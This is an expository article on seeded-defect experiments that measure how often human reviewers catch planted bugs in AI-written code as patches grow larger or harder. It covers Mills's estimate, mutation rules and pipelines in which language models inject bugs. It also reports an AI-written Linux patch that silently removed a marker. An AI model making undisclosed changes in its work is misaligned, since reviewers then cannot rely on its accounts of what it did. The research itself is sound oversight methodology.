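# Seeded-defect experiments on human reviewers of increasingly complex AI-written code

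## What a seeded-defect experiment measures

A seeded-defect experiment tests how well people find mistakes in code. The experimenters plant known flaws in the code, give it to reviewers who do not know where the flaws are, and count how many the reviewers report. The idea dates from about 1970 and has a new use now that people have to approve code written by AI models. If that code becomes too long or intricate for reviewers to follow, they should catch a smaller share of the planted flaws, and an experiment could show how much smaller. Nobody has yet published an experiment that runs the whole test on AI-written code in a series of increasing sizes.

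### A patch with one flaw

A patch is a proposed change to a program. Reviewers see it as a diff, which marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. A patch submitted for review is called a pull request. In code review, another person reads the patch, asks questions or demands corrections, and finally approves or rejects it.

Take an insurer that sells one-year policies and refunds part of the premium when a customer cancels early. The old program counted the months left. The insurer now wants the refund to follow the days left, as a share of the days in the policy year, and a programmer (or an AI model) submits this:

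```
- refund = premium * months_left / 12
+ refund = premium * days_left / 365
```

Before anyone reads the patch, a computer usually runs tests on it. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, describe testing as running a program on representative data and comparing the actual results with the expected ones, and they call it "difficult, time consuming, and often inadequate". Suppose this patch passes two tests, both for a policy that covers 2027 and costs $730. A customer who cancels with 73 days left should get back $146, and one who cancels at once, with 365 days left, should get back all $730.

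If the same policy is sold for 2028, a leap year, a customer who cancels at once has 366 days left, and the program pays out $732, two dollars more than the customer paid. None of the visible tests cover a leap year. A held-out test, which the reviewers do not see, could cover one and so prove that the defect is real. A human reviewer could also catch the defect by noticing the number 365 in the code and asking whether every year has that many days.

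The new line's arithmetic is valid, but the line is wrong because the insurer asked for something else. If the contract had fixed the divisor at 365, the same patch would be correct. The example adapts a planted bug from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review. Several of the paper's bugs are of this type, each an error only against a convention that a reader cannot infer from the code.

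A divisor of 365 is a natural defect if the patch's author wrote it by mistake, and a seeded defect if an experimenter substituted it for the correct divisor. The reviewer sees the same line either way, but in the second case the experimenter knows for certain that the flaw is there.

### Why review records give no detection rate

The detection rate is the share of reviews of a defective patch in which the reviewer identifies the defect. It can't be calculated from ordinary records because they don't show how many defects reviewers missed. For example, if a company's records show that reviewers caught 40 defects last month, they may have caught 89% of 45 defects or 10% of 400.

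Defects that escape review enter the records only if somebody notices them later, and even then people may disagree about what they have found. According to a report on the Linux news site LWN, quoted in a reader's comment by lucaswerkmeister (2025) in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, an AI model wrote an entire patch that went into Linux 6.15. The patch removed a marker that hints at how the computer should store some data, without mentioning the removal. In *ReviewGPT*, nevets (2025), the maintainer who accepted the patch, reported missing the removal because the patch seemed to come from a colleague who would have mentioned it. That colleague, sashal (2025), in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, had missed it too. The maintainer first took the removal for a bug but then decided that the program could probably do without the marker, so it is unclear whether a count of missed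 defects should include the removal.

Counting later bug fixes is an imperfect way to measure what reviewers miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used one company's records to check how often a developer whose pull request was merged opened a bug-fixing one in the same place within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others, against a base rate of 45.5%. Pull requests for new features also followed 4.8 points more often, which suggests that the developers were more active overall rather than that review was lax. The study found no sign of a disproportionate increase in fixes (p = 0.78), and it calls the result only suggestive because its data tied fixes to earlier changes very loosely. Better data would tighten that link, but the count would still omit defects that nobody has run into yet.

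Automatic checkers produce large counts, but many of their flags concern tidiness. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran standard analysis tools over code by people and by AI models, and the tools flagged 429,247 "defects" in the human-written Python alone, or roughly 227,000 without one group of findings. Of the flags on code from a DeepSeek model, 64,279 were for units of the program that offered too few functions to the rest of it. A checker of this sort would not flag 365.

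The records are also a poor guide to whether a person looked at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, and people often took part by steering an agent rather than giving their own judgement. So if a pull request was accepted without objections, a person may have read it carefully and found nothing, or no person may have read it.

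### Planting supplies the denominator

An experimenter who plants the leap-year flaw knows how many defects there are to find. If fifty reviewers get the patch and thirty point out that the refund is wrong in leap years, the detection rate for that defect in that patch is 60%. The flaw should let the program run, since a computer would reject a spelling mistake in the code before any reviewer saw it. The Encyclopedia.com entry *seeding* gives the typical example of a condition changed from "less than" to "less than or equal".

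The experiment needs clean patches as well as defective ones, to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to everything would score 100% on the defective patches. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) shows why this matters, although its reviewers were AI models, not people. Its benchmark held 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 went on to review. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of these and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes, so they would have looked like the best reviewers if the benchmark had included only defects.

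In one set of results from the same benchmark, the reviewing model rejected 46 defective changes, but only 44 of them for the defect the experimenters had planted. It rejected the other two without detecting the planted defect, so treating every rejection as a detection would have counted two too many.

Researchers know how many defects they seeded, but that number may be too small to estimate the catch rate precisely. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor caught 10 of 12 seeded defects, or 83%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit such a result, runs from 55% to 95%, so the auditor could plausibly miss almost half of all defects or only one in twenty.

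### Mills's estimate

Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, proposed planting errors for a different purpose, to estimate how many mistakes remained in a program. His list of papers, *Publications of H.D. Mills* (2017), dates the technical report on the idea to July 1970. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a study for the US Air Force, credits him with the suggestion and compares it to the way biologists count wild animals. They release marked animals into a population, catch a sample, and estimate the population's size from the share of the sample that is marked.

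For programs the estimate is:

natural defects in total = natural defects found × defects planted / planted defects found

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 defects, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 natural ones. The reviewers have found 60% of the planted defects. If they are equally good at finding natural defects, then the 9 they found are 60% of the natural total. That total would be 9 × 20/12 = 15, with 6 natural defects still hidden.

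The formula fails if the searchers find no planted defects, because it then divides by zero. The Air Force study gives a variant that avoids this by adding one to each count. For the same search, the variant estimates about 14.5 natural defects, which is close to the original formula's result, but the two differ more when the searchers find very few of the planted defects.

The estimate assumes that planted and natural defects are equally easy to find. According to the Air Force study, it is doubtful that errors are so uniform. Some are found at once, while others are missed in every search. When a natural error is hard to find for reasons specific to it, the estimate is too low because it covers only the easier errors. In the worked example, suppose the searchers find natural defects at half the rate of planted ones, 30% instead of 60%. The 9 they found would then imply 30 natural defects,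 with 21 still hidden rather than 6.

Yip (1995), in *Estimating the Number of Errors In a System Using a Martingale Approach*, allows seeded and natural defects to differ in how easy they are to find, but the experimenter has to know the ratio between their detection rates beforehand. The ratio can't be estimated from the search results, because finding few natural defects could mean that there were few or that they were hard to find.

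A test of reviewers uses only the first step of Mills's calculation, the share of planted defects found, which was 12 out of 20, or 60%. In 1971, Gerald Weinberg proposed planting defects to train and assess programmers. His model was the radar room, where a system put artificial aircraft on the screen to keep the operators alert and to score them. The 60% measures how well these searchers found these planted defects, whatever the natural ones are like. Applying it to natural defects requires the assumption that both kinds are equally easy to find.

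Capture-recapture estimates the total number of defects without planting any, by comparing what several people find in the same code. If two reviewers working separately find ten defects each and eight are the same, there are probably few others (10 × 10/8, or about 12 in all). If only two are the same, the estimate is 50. The method requires separate counts of the defects that only one inspector found, that only the other found, and that both found, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017). Everyday review seldom produces such counts, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors. A more serious problem is that reviewers can share blind spots, as when two experienced people overlooked the same missing marker in the Linux patch. A flaw that everyone overlooks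 adds nothing to any of the counts, whereas a planted defect stays in the denominator of the detection rate even if nobody finds it.

### Three meanings of "code outgrows its reviewers"

People who worry that AI-written code is becoming too complex for its reviewers may mean any of three claims. Testing each claim requires a different experiment, and evidence against one doesn't necessarily count against the other two.

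The simplest claim is that reviewers miss more defects in larger patches. An experiment can test this by putting the leap-year flaw into both the one-line patch above and an 800-line patch that also reworks the invoices and customer letters, keeping the faulty line the same. If the claim is right, fewer reviewers will catch the flaw in the longer patch. A detection rate that stayed level from the shortest patches to the longest would count against the claim if the experiment was large enough to rule out a meaningful drop. With only a dozen reviews at each size, a level rate would be very weak evidence.

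Perhaps length matters less than what a reader has to keep in mind. In one 100-line patch, each line may make sense on its own, while in another of the same length, the reader must work out how a value set in one file affects a calculation in a different file. The difficulty claim is that reviewers detect fewer defects in the second kind of patch. *The Specification as Quality Gate* offers a hint that difficulty can matter in short code. It planted one bug in each of five Python functions, and detection by AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the relevant rule was and, in a later experiment, on which family of models did the reviewing. Reviewers could tell from the arithmetic that a tax calculation used a flat rate instead of brackets. But when a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates, all five runs of the AI review complained about something else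 and declared the code correct. Each function had a different bug, so the result can't be used to separate the effect of hard code from that of a hard flaw, or to draw conclusions about human reviewers.

If reviewers found defects equally often in easy and hard patches of the same length, that would count against the claim that difficulty lowers detection. The experimenters would have to grade the patches' difficulty before any reviewer saw them, because if "hard" just meant the patches in which reviewers missed the defect, no result could count against the claim.

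The third claim is that people catch fewer defects as the author model, the AI model that wrote the patch, becomes more capable. This might happen because people trust more polished code, or because the code solves problems in ways a human programmer would not think of. To test the claim, experimenters would take patches for the same tasks from weaker and stronger models, match them for size and difficulty, and plant equivalent defects in them. Equal detection rates across the models would count against the claim. If detection fell with capability in unmatched patches but not in matched ones, stronger models would be making review harder only by writing longer or more difficult code, and smaller patches might solve that problem.

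Natural defects cannot settle this last question, because the kinds of defects vary with the author. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found that the analysis tools flagged different kinds of problems in code written by humans and by different models. If reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects in one model's code than in another's, the reason might be only that the defects are of a different kind.

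Even a clear fall in the share of planted defects that reviewers catch would not show that more defects reach users. Suppose an older model leaves 10 defects in every hundred patches and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 3 get through. A newer model leaves 4 and reviewers catch only 40%, so 2.4 get through. The software is slightly better even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching defects. A seeded-defect experiment can establish the two catch rates, but researchers have to measure separately how many defects each model leaves in its code.

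## Planting a defect in an AI-written patch

An experimenter can get a known defect in an AI-written patch in four ways. A person can write it, a program can create it by mechanically altering the code, a language model can insert it, or someone can find a mistake the author model already made. The choice affects the cost of the experiment. It also affects the result, because reviewers may spot a plus sign changed to a minus far more often than a misread instruction.

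### Where known defects come from

Software testing research has relied on hand-planted defects for decades. Much of it used the Siemens programs, a set of seven C programs of at most 513 lines each. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, report that ten people planted the faults in these programs, working mostly independently and trying to make them realistic. A person can aim a defect at a particular requirement and a particular line, and OpenAI had people insert bugs by hand for a study of AI-assisted reviewing. But every defect takes skilled labour, and its realism is a matter of opinion. Later selection can distort the set further. The creators of the Siemens faults discarded about 38% of their candidates because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch.

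Mechanical mutation takes the opinion out. A program goes through the code line by line and applies fixed rules wherever they fit, and each application produces one altered version, a mutant. Andrews and colleagues used four kinds of rule:

- replace a whole number with 0, 1, −1 or one of its neighbours
- swap an operator for another of the same type, such as "less than" for "less than or equal"
- reverse the condition in an "if" or "while" statement
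- delete a statement

On a program of 5,905 lines, these rules produced 11,379 mutants that compiled into runnable programs. The rules therefore produce many mutants with little effort, and another team can apply them to get the same ones. But they produce only small slips. If the insurer's refund code correctly divides by a variable that holds the length of the policy year, none of the four rules will replace that variable with 365. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

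A language model can fit a defect to the code around it. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared model-written faults with rule-based ones in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. The model could rewrite how the code handled errors, or change several related statements together, without anyone writing a rule for it. It could also change several behaviours at once or replace too much of the original code, which is a problem for an experiment that needs one defect in one known place.

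Tight instructions help a model plant a single bug at a known position. *Tricky²* (2026) asked GPT-5 and another OpenAI model to insert exactly one bug from a fixed list of types, leave comments and formatting alone, and report where they made the change. Such instructions don't make the bugs realistic, though. In *BugPilot* (2025), an AI agent told to break existing programs produced bugs with little variety, and most were far simpler than real ones.

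Natural defects avoid the problem of invented mistakes, but collecting them is slow. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, started with 1,179 changes that the developers of five Java programs had marked as bug fixes. They got 836 of the faulty versions to compile and reproduced the fault with a test in 437 of those. They then separated each fix by hand from unrelated changes, with two people checking every case, and ended up with 357 usable faults. An experimenter who works this way can't choose where a defect sits or how large the patch around it is. The collection also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

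Natural defects in AI-written code are even harder to collect from existing projects. *Tricky²* calls them more realistic than inserted ones but infeasible to gather at scale, because records seldom show which code a model wrote and researchers have little access to private code. An experimenter can instead give the author model hundreds of tasks and keep the wrong patches. Wrong patches from automatic repair tools are natural defects too. *BugPilot* similarly asked an agent to add features to existing programs and collected the bugs it introduced by accident. These accidental bugs were harder for three AI models to fix than the ones the agent had inserted on purpose.

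### Bugs planted while students worked

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, built a pipeline that plants defects in AI-written code moments after the model writes it. They used it in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, where students described a programming task in ordinary language and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the code. The pipeline handled each reply as follows:

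1. The platform runs the model's code on hidden tests.
2. If the code fails, the student receives it unchanged. The researchers count this as a natural bug.
3. If the code passes, it goes back to the same model, which now has instructions to act as an expert in injecting bugs. The model writes five faulty variants.
4. The platform compiles and tests the variants, and the first one that compiles but fails a test replaces the correct code.
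5. If none of the five qualifies, the student receives the correct code after all. This happened in about 7% of turns, a turn being one student's response to one reply from the model.

The fourth step matters most for anyone who wants to copy the method. A model can report that it inserted a bug when it only rearranged the code, and running the variant shows whether the bug is there.

Most of the injected bugs were slips in a single line. In a task to count negative numbers, one variant added two to the count each time instead of one. In a sorting task, an inner loop began at the start of the list segment instead of just after the current element. The pipeline produced between 43 and 112 distinct bugs per task, after the researchers merged variants that differed only in comments, formatting or names.

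The study covered 917 students and 2,636 sessions, where a session is one student's work on one of five tasks. The sessions contained 6,071 turns in which the student had to deal with faulty code. Students reacted quite differently to the two kinds of bug. These figures are for the first turn of a session:

| | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
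| Student asked the model again first | 31% | 52% |
| Immediate success | 90% | 51% |
| Median size of the student's edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

These results don't show that injected bugs are inherently easier. The pipeline injected a bug only when the student's description had already led to correct code, so that bug was the program's only fault. After a natural bug, the description itself was often wrong or incomplete. The measure of success also favoured injected bugs. If a student asked the model again, the researchers counted a success when the model's next code was correct before the pipeline injected any new bug. This was likely after an injected bug, because the model had just written correct code for much the same request.

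The mix of tasks can't explain the whole gap, because success was higher after injected bugs in each of the four tasks with enough data to test. Pădurean and colleagues still decline to interpret the gap as a causal difference in difficulty, which seems right.

For a study of code review, the more serious limitation is that the students didn't have to discover that anything was wrong. Their instructions said that the model was likely to make mistakes and that they should read its code carefully. About nine in ten turns began with faulty code, so a student who always assumed a bug would rarely have been wrong. Most importantly, the platform showed them the failed test, so they knew the code was defective and had an input that made it fail. The 90% therefore measures how often students got past a defect that a computer had already found. A reviewer of an ordinary patch usually sees that the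 tests have passed and has to work out whether there is a defect at all.

### Four checks before a defect goes to reviewers

A review experiment can keep the pipeline's cycle of writing and running variants, but it needs a different rule for accepting them. Pădurean and colleagues accepted a variant if it failed a test whose result the student would see. Such a variant is useless for testing reviewers because the failed test reveals the defect.

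The experimenters should start with an AI-written patch that passes both the visible and the held-out tests. After they alter it, the patch must still pass every visible test but fail at least one held-out test. It must also contradict a requirement that the reviewers have in writing, because otherwise a reviewer who approves it may have a different but reasonable idea of what the program should do. Finally, the change must leave no stylistic trace, such as a stray comment or an unusual variable name, that would let a reviewer find the altered line without understanding it.

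Suppose the insurer from the leap-year example writes down two rules. A customer who cancels gets back the unused share of the premium, counted in days. A customer with fewer than 30 days left gets nothing. An author model submits this correct patch:

```
+ def refund(premium, days_left, days_in_policy):
+     if days_left < 30:
+         return 0
+     return round(premium * days_left / days_in_policy, 2)
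```

The visible tests use a $730 policy that runs for 365 days. With 73 days left the refund should be $146, and with 10 days left it should be zero. There are two held-out tests. One takes the same policy with exactly 30 days left, for a refund of $60. The other takes a $500 policy with 100 days left, where the original patch pays $136.99. The experimenters consider five changes:

| Change to the patch | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Decision |
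|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the division by `days_in_policy` | Fail: the refund is $53,290 | Not needed | Reject: the tests already expose it |
| `days_left < 30` becomes `days_left <= 29` | Pass | Pass | Reject: for whole days, nothing has changed |
| Round down to the cent instead of to the nearest cent | Pass | Fail: $136.98 instead of $136.99 | Reject: neither rule mentions rounding |
| `days_left < 30` becomes `days_left <= 30`, with the new comment "no refund in the last month" | Pass | Fail: zero instead of $60 | Reject: the only comment in the patch marks the altered line |
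| `days_left < 30` becomes `days_left <= 30` | Pass | Fail: zero instead of $60 | Accept |

The accepted defect costs a customer $60 if they have exactly 30 days left. A reviewer can find it by comparing the words "fewer than 30" with the condition in the code. The experimenters now add the change to the patch, so reviewers see a single diff from the old program to the faulty new one. A diff between the correct and faulty versions would reveal the altered line.

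The change to `<= 29` is an equivalent mutant, testing researchers' term for a version that looks different but always behaves the same as the original. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant. Andrews and colleagues treated a mutant as equivalent if none of their thousands of tests distinguished it from the original, though they admitted this may sometimes be wrong. Researchers running a review experiment can be stricter and discard any change for which they have no failing test.

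The rounding example shows why a failing test isn't enough either. Held-out tests derived from the original patch's behaviour will also enforce choices that the author model made for no stated reason. Someone who didn't plant the defect should therefore check that the written requirements rule out the faulty result.

The failure also has to come from the planted change. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark that uses AI agents to insert bugs, forbids the agent from claiming success for a failure unrelated to its bug. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had agents plant many bugs in machine-learning projects, then compared the clean and buggy versions to isolate the changes that made performance worse. A single defect is easier to check. The experimenters restore the original condition, rerun the held-out test and see whether the customer gets the $60.

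Traces of the planting are harder to rule out than the other problems. Suppose the author model had written the comment "no refund under 30 days" above the condition. Planting `<= 30` below it would make the code contradict the comment, which a reviewer could notice without looking at the insurer's rules. A model that had misread the rule would probably have written a comment with the same mistake. The experimenters could change the comment to match the defect, but they should then do so for every patch of this type and record the change.

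Editing can leave subtler marks, particularly if one model wrote the patch and another planted the defect. One precaution is to have the model that plants defects also make harmless edits to the clean patches, such as changing `days_left < 30` to the equivalent `30 > days_left`. Both kinds of patch would then show signs of editing, and a reviewer who reacted to those signs would raise false alarms as well as catch defects.

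These checks remove some defects and so change the detection rate. Requiring the defective patch to pass the visible tests is fair, because natural defects usually reach a reviewer only after getting past the tests too. Selecting further for difficulty is less fair. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) kept only the most challenging faults from a set that language models had written, and even improved test suites caught at most about 30% of them. That figure is informative about hard faults but would be badly misleading as an estimate for faults in general. A review experiment that kept only the defects a few trial reviewers had missed would have the same problem.

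### Whether planted defects stand in for real ones

A defect can pass all four checks and still be unlike the mistakes AI models make. Testing researchers have long had a similar worry about mutants, and they have data on it.

Andrews and colleagues used a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults, which its developers had corrected during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and ran them on the real faults and on a sample of mutants. The median set caught 76% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. In the seven Siemens programs, whose hand-planted faults were meant to be realistic, the tests' detection rate averaged 22 percentage points lower for those faults than for mutants. The most likely reason is that human judgement and the filtering had made the hand-planted faults unusually hard to detect. The mutants therefore looked more like real faults than the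 hand-planted faults did, although the evidence on real faults comes from a single program.

Just and colleagues studied a broader sample of 357 faults, which they had extracted from five Java programs. When developers fix a fault, they often add a test that exposes it. The researchers checked whether each such test also caught mutants that the older tests had missed, and for 73% of the faults it did. Stronger or additional mutation rules would have helped with some of the rest. But 63 faults, or about 17% of the total, had no obvious counterpart in any mutant. In 37 of these, the developers had used a wrong algorithm and had to modify or rewrite it. In another, the code used a percentage where it needed a cumulative percentage. Both versions were valid code, and only someone who knew the purpose of the calculation could tell which was right.

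The match is weaker for individual mutants. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault, and about half of the real faults had at least one such mutant. An experimenter who picks a few mutants at random will therefore mostly get defects that don't resemble any particular one of those real faults.

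All three studies measured detection by tests, not by people reading code. A test catches a defect if it runs the program on an input that triggers it, no matter how the faulty line looks, while a person can find a defect because a line looks odd. Anyone reading a loop that counts negative numbers would probably notice a line that adds two to the count. If a wrong starting value in another file made the count wrong, the same tests might fail, but a reader could easily miss it. The 73% therefore isn't evidence of whether human reviewers find mutants and real faults equally often.

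In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven language models completed code at places where human programmers had once made mistakes, and 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. This is some reason to use old human bugs as realistic defects in AI-written patches. However, the researchers deliberately chose places where people had gone wrong, and the newest models they tested were from the GPT-4 generation.

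In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, however, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) found differences across more than 500,000 samples. Automatic checkers flagged more unused code and leftover debugging instructions in the AI-written samples, and more flawed algorithms and poor error handling in the human-written ones. Again, these warnings are not proven failures.

The bugs that people find hard to diagnose may be a better guide to what to plant. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models for programming. The respondents found most bugs in the models' code easy to identify, but they had difficulty with misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions, and forgotten edge cases. Mutation can imitate a forgotten edge case, as the 30-day refund shows, but it is poorly suited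 to imitating a misunderstanding that affects a whole patch.

Language models can also plant defects. In *SWE-Hub* (2026), an AI agent picks code that other parts of the program depend on and rewrites a whole block so that the failure shows up elsewhere. The system keeps the result only if a test that used to pass now fails. A review experiment would have to use a held-out test for this. Such defects are less obviously artificial than a swapped operator, but it is still unknown whether they are as hard to spot as a model's own mistakes.

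The objection about realism is therefore strong against applying the detection rate for planted defects to natural ones. It is weaker against comparing small and large patches that contain the same planted defect, because a defect that is unrealistically easy to find will be so in both. But the comparison could still mislead if patch size affects some defects more than others. A reviewer can check `<= 30` against the insurer's rule without following the rest of the patch, but may notice a misread instruction only after following all of it. An experiment that used only swapped operators might then find a small drop in detection as patches grow, even if the drop for real misunderstandings is large.

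The best remedy is probably to use both kinds of defect. The experimenters could plant most of the defects, for control, and add a smaller number of natural ones from the same author model, in code that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out test and contradicts a written requirement. Comparing the two detection rates in patches of similar size and difficulty would show whether the planted defects were easier to find than that sample of real mistakes. It would also give a rough value for the ratio that Yip's version of Mills's estimate requires in advance. The natural sample would still be incomplete, because it could include only mistakes that a held-out test had exposed.

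## Making patches larger or harder without changing the defect

The defect planted in the insurer's refund code, `days_left <= 30` where the rules require `< 30`, can appear in a patch of four lines or eight hundred. If reviewers catch it less often in the longer patch, something about the surrounding code must be responsible. To find out what, the experimenters have to define "larger" and "harder", and then change one thing at a time.

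### What to measure besides lines

The usual measure of a patch is its number of changed lines, counting both additions and removals. At least five other properties could make a defect harder to find, and each can rise while the line count stays the same:

| Measure | How to count it | How to raise it without adding lines |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | Files with at least one changed line | Spread the same code over more files |
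| Purposes | Separate requests that the patch fulfils | Replace half of the refund code with an unrelated change to invoices |
| Branching | Points where the program chooses between paths | Replace plain arithmetic with "if" statements |
| Distance | Lines or files between the pieces of code that together reveal the defect | Move one of the pieces to another file |
| Domain knowledge | Facts that a reviewer needs and the code doesn't contain | Delete the comment that states the rule, so that only the insurer's contract has it |

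Distance and domain knowledge depend on the defect as well as the patch, so the same patch can be easy to check for one defect and hard to check for another.

Line count alone is a poor measure of review difficulty because some lines take far more effort to review than others. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers carrying out 25 real reviews. The largest change added 17,030 lines and removed 17,490, mainly because it included a huge automatically generated file. The reviewers found generated files, documentation, tests and renamings easy to review, but had difficulty with complex logic, chains of events and parallel processing.

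Length did affect how reviewers read, though. They mostly read changes of 176 lines or fewer from top to bottom. They often split larger changes into chunks, or started with the easy parts or the core. One reviewer said that if a pull request was really big, he trusted the automatic tests. A reviewer who relies on those tests will miss every properly seeded defect, because the experimenters choose defects that pass the visible tests.

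Project records can't easily separate these measures because they tend to rise together. *The standard coder* (2019) used a model to predict how much effort the same change would take to write if it touched more files. The predicted effort rose, but changes to few files are usually smaller, and that difference in size had a far larger effect. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change touched more directories, but nobody had moved the same code into more directories to test whether that made the defect harder to find.

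*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of purposes in a pull request while keeping the code changes and defects the same. The researchers planted three defects in about 100 lines of changes to a Java game. Half of the 28 participants received a single pull request that mixed new behaviour for one of the player's enemies with a reorganisation of existing code. The other half received these as two separate pull requests. The first group found 20 of a possible 42 defects and the second found 17, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The mixed patch did lead to more false alarms, six against one. With so few participants, the study can't rule out an effect on detection. Only one person found the third defect, so the detection comparison depends almost entirely on the other two.

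### From 0% to 100% within single functions

Domain knowledge can matter a great deal even in very little code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports three small experiments in which each reviewer checked every function five times. In the second, which used five functions, detection by AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a search loop that stops at the wrong point. Claude, Anthropic's model, caught every bug in every run. In the second experiment, the bugs broke the conventions of particular trades. Claude caught three of them in every run, caught another in four of the five runs, and missed one every time. Size is unlikely to explain these differences, because Claude read one function at a time.

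Two results from the third experiment, which used four AI reviewers and a new set of bugs, are better evidence because the function stayed the same or nearly the same. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap in all five runs, and the other three reviewers never did. Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from the reviewers.

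In another function, an unused line that loaded a date tool hinted at the bug. Removing the line made the function slightly shorter, but Amazon's reviewer then found the bug in two of Zietsman's five runs, down from all five.

The samples are very small, and five runs of one model are more like five answers from one person than answers from five people. Zietsman calls the results directional rather than statistically significant, and chose the bugs to test a hypothesis instead of sampling them from real work. The reviewers were all AI models working without a specification, whereas a person could look up the fuel rule or ask a pilot. The experiments show that a detection rate can vary hugely even when the code doesn't grow, but not how much it would vary for people.

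In the first run of the trade-convention test, the description above each function stated the convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the text next to it. Zietsman replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and reran the test. A study with human reviewers could have the same flaw. The reviewers still need to be given the rule in writing, but the experiment can vary where it appears, from a comment beside the code to page nine of the insurer's contract.

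The experimenters should at least record which defects depend on such a rule. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, separates planted defects detectable from the code alone, such as a call that still uses a renamed function's old name, from breaches of a project's own conventions.

### One feature in three sizes

A nested design makes the patch larger while keeping the faulty lines the same. The experimenters prepare several versions of one feature, each containing the next smaller version unchanged. For the insurer, a 50-line version might calculate the refund, a 200-line version might also correct the invoice, and an 800-line version might add letters to customers and a screen where staff can approve exceptions.

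These sizes aren't standard, but each is four times the previous one, and they can be compared with sizes reported elsewhere. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), the company's review tools labelled changes of 30 to 99 lines "medium-size" and used increasingly disparaging labels above 300. The 200-line version is slightly longer than the changes that reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* mostly read straight through.

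The same design can test distance if the experimenters split the refund defect into two pieces:

```
+ REFUND_CUTOFF_DAYS = 30

+     if days_left <= REFUND_CUTOFF_DAYS:
+         return 0
```

The defect is a mismatch between a cutoff of 30 and a `<=` comparison, and changing either the cutoff to 29 or the comparison to `<` would fix it. In the local form, the cutoff is directly above the comparison, while the delocalised form moves it to a separate settings file, so a reviewer has to read both files to see the error. Both forms pass the same visible tests and fail the same held-out test.

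With three sizes and two forms, each feature has six defective patches. If detection of the local form stays level as the patch grows while detection of the delocalised form falls, that would suggest that reviewers of a large patch can still check single lines but lose track of how the lines fit together. This is plausible, since *Does Order Matter?* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that the demands of reasoning about delocalised bugs and large or multi-file changes often exceed working memory. About the same number of changed lines should separate the two pieces of the delocalised defect at every size. Otherwise the distance between them would grow with the patch, and either the distance or the patch size could explain the fall.

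### Rotating the patches among reviewers

A reviewer who has found the cutoff error in the 50-line version will look for it in the 800-line version, so no reviewer should see the same feature twice. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024), a review of studies in which each participant works under several conditions, calls this effect carryover. Waiting between versions, as medical researchers do to let a drug leave the body, is unlikely to remove it because people can't easily unlearn what they know about software.

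The experimenters can avoid this problem by using several features, each with its own defect. The plan below uses three features from the insurer's program, nine groups of reviewers, and both clean and defective patches.

| Group | Refunds | Claims | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 lines, local | 200 lines, delocalised | 800 lines, clean |
| 2 | 50 lines, delocalised | 200 lines, clean | 800 lines, local |
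| 3 | 50 lines, clean | 200 lines, local | 800 lines, delocalised |
| 4 | 200 lines, local | 800 lines, delocalised | 50 lines, clean |
| 5 | 200 lines, delocalised | 800 lines, clean | 50 lines, local |
| 6 | 200 lines, clean | 800 lines, local | 50 lines, delocalised |
| 7 | 800 lines, local | 50 lines, delocalised | 200 lines, clean |
| 8 | 800 lines, delocalised | 50 lines, clean | 200 lines, local |
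| 9 | 800 lines, clean | 50 lines, local | 200 lines, delocalised |

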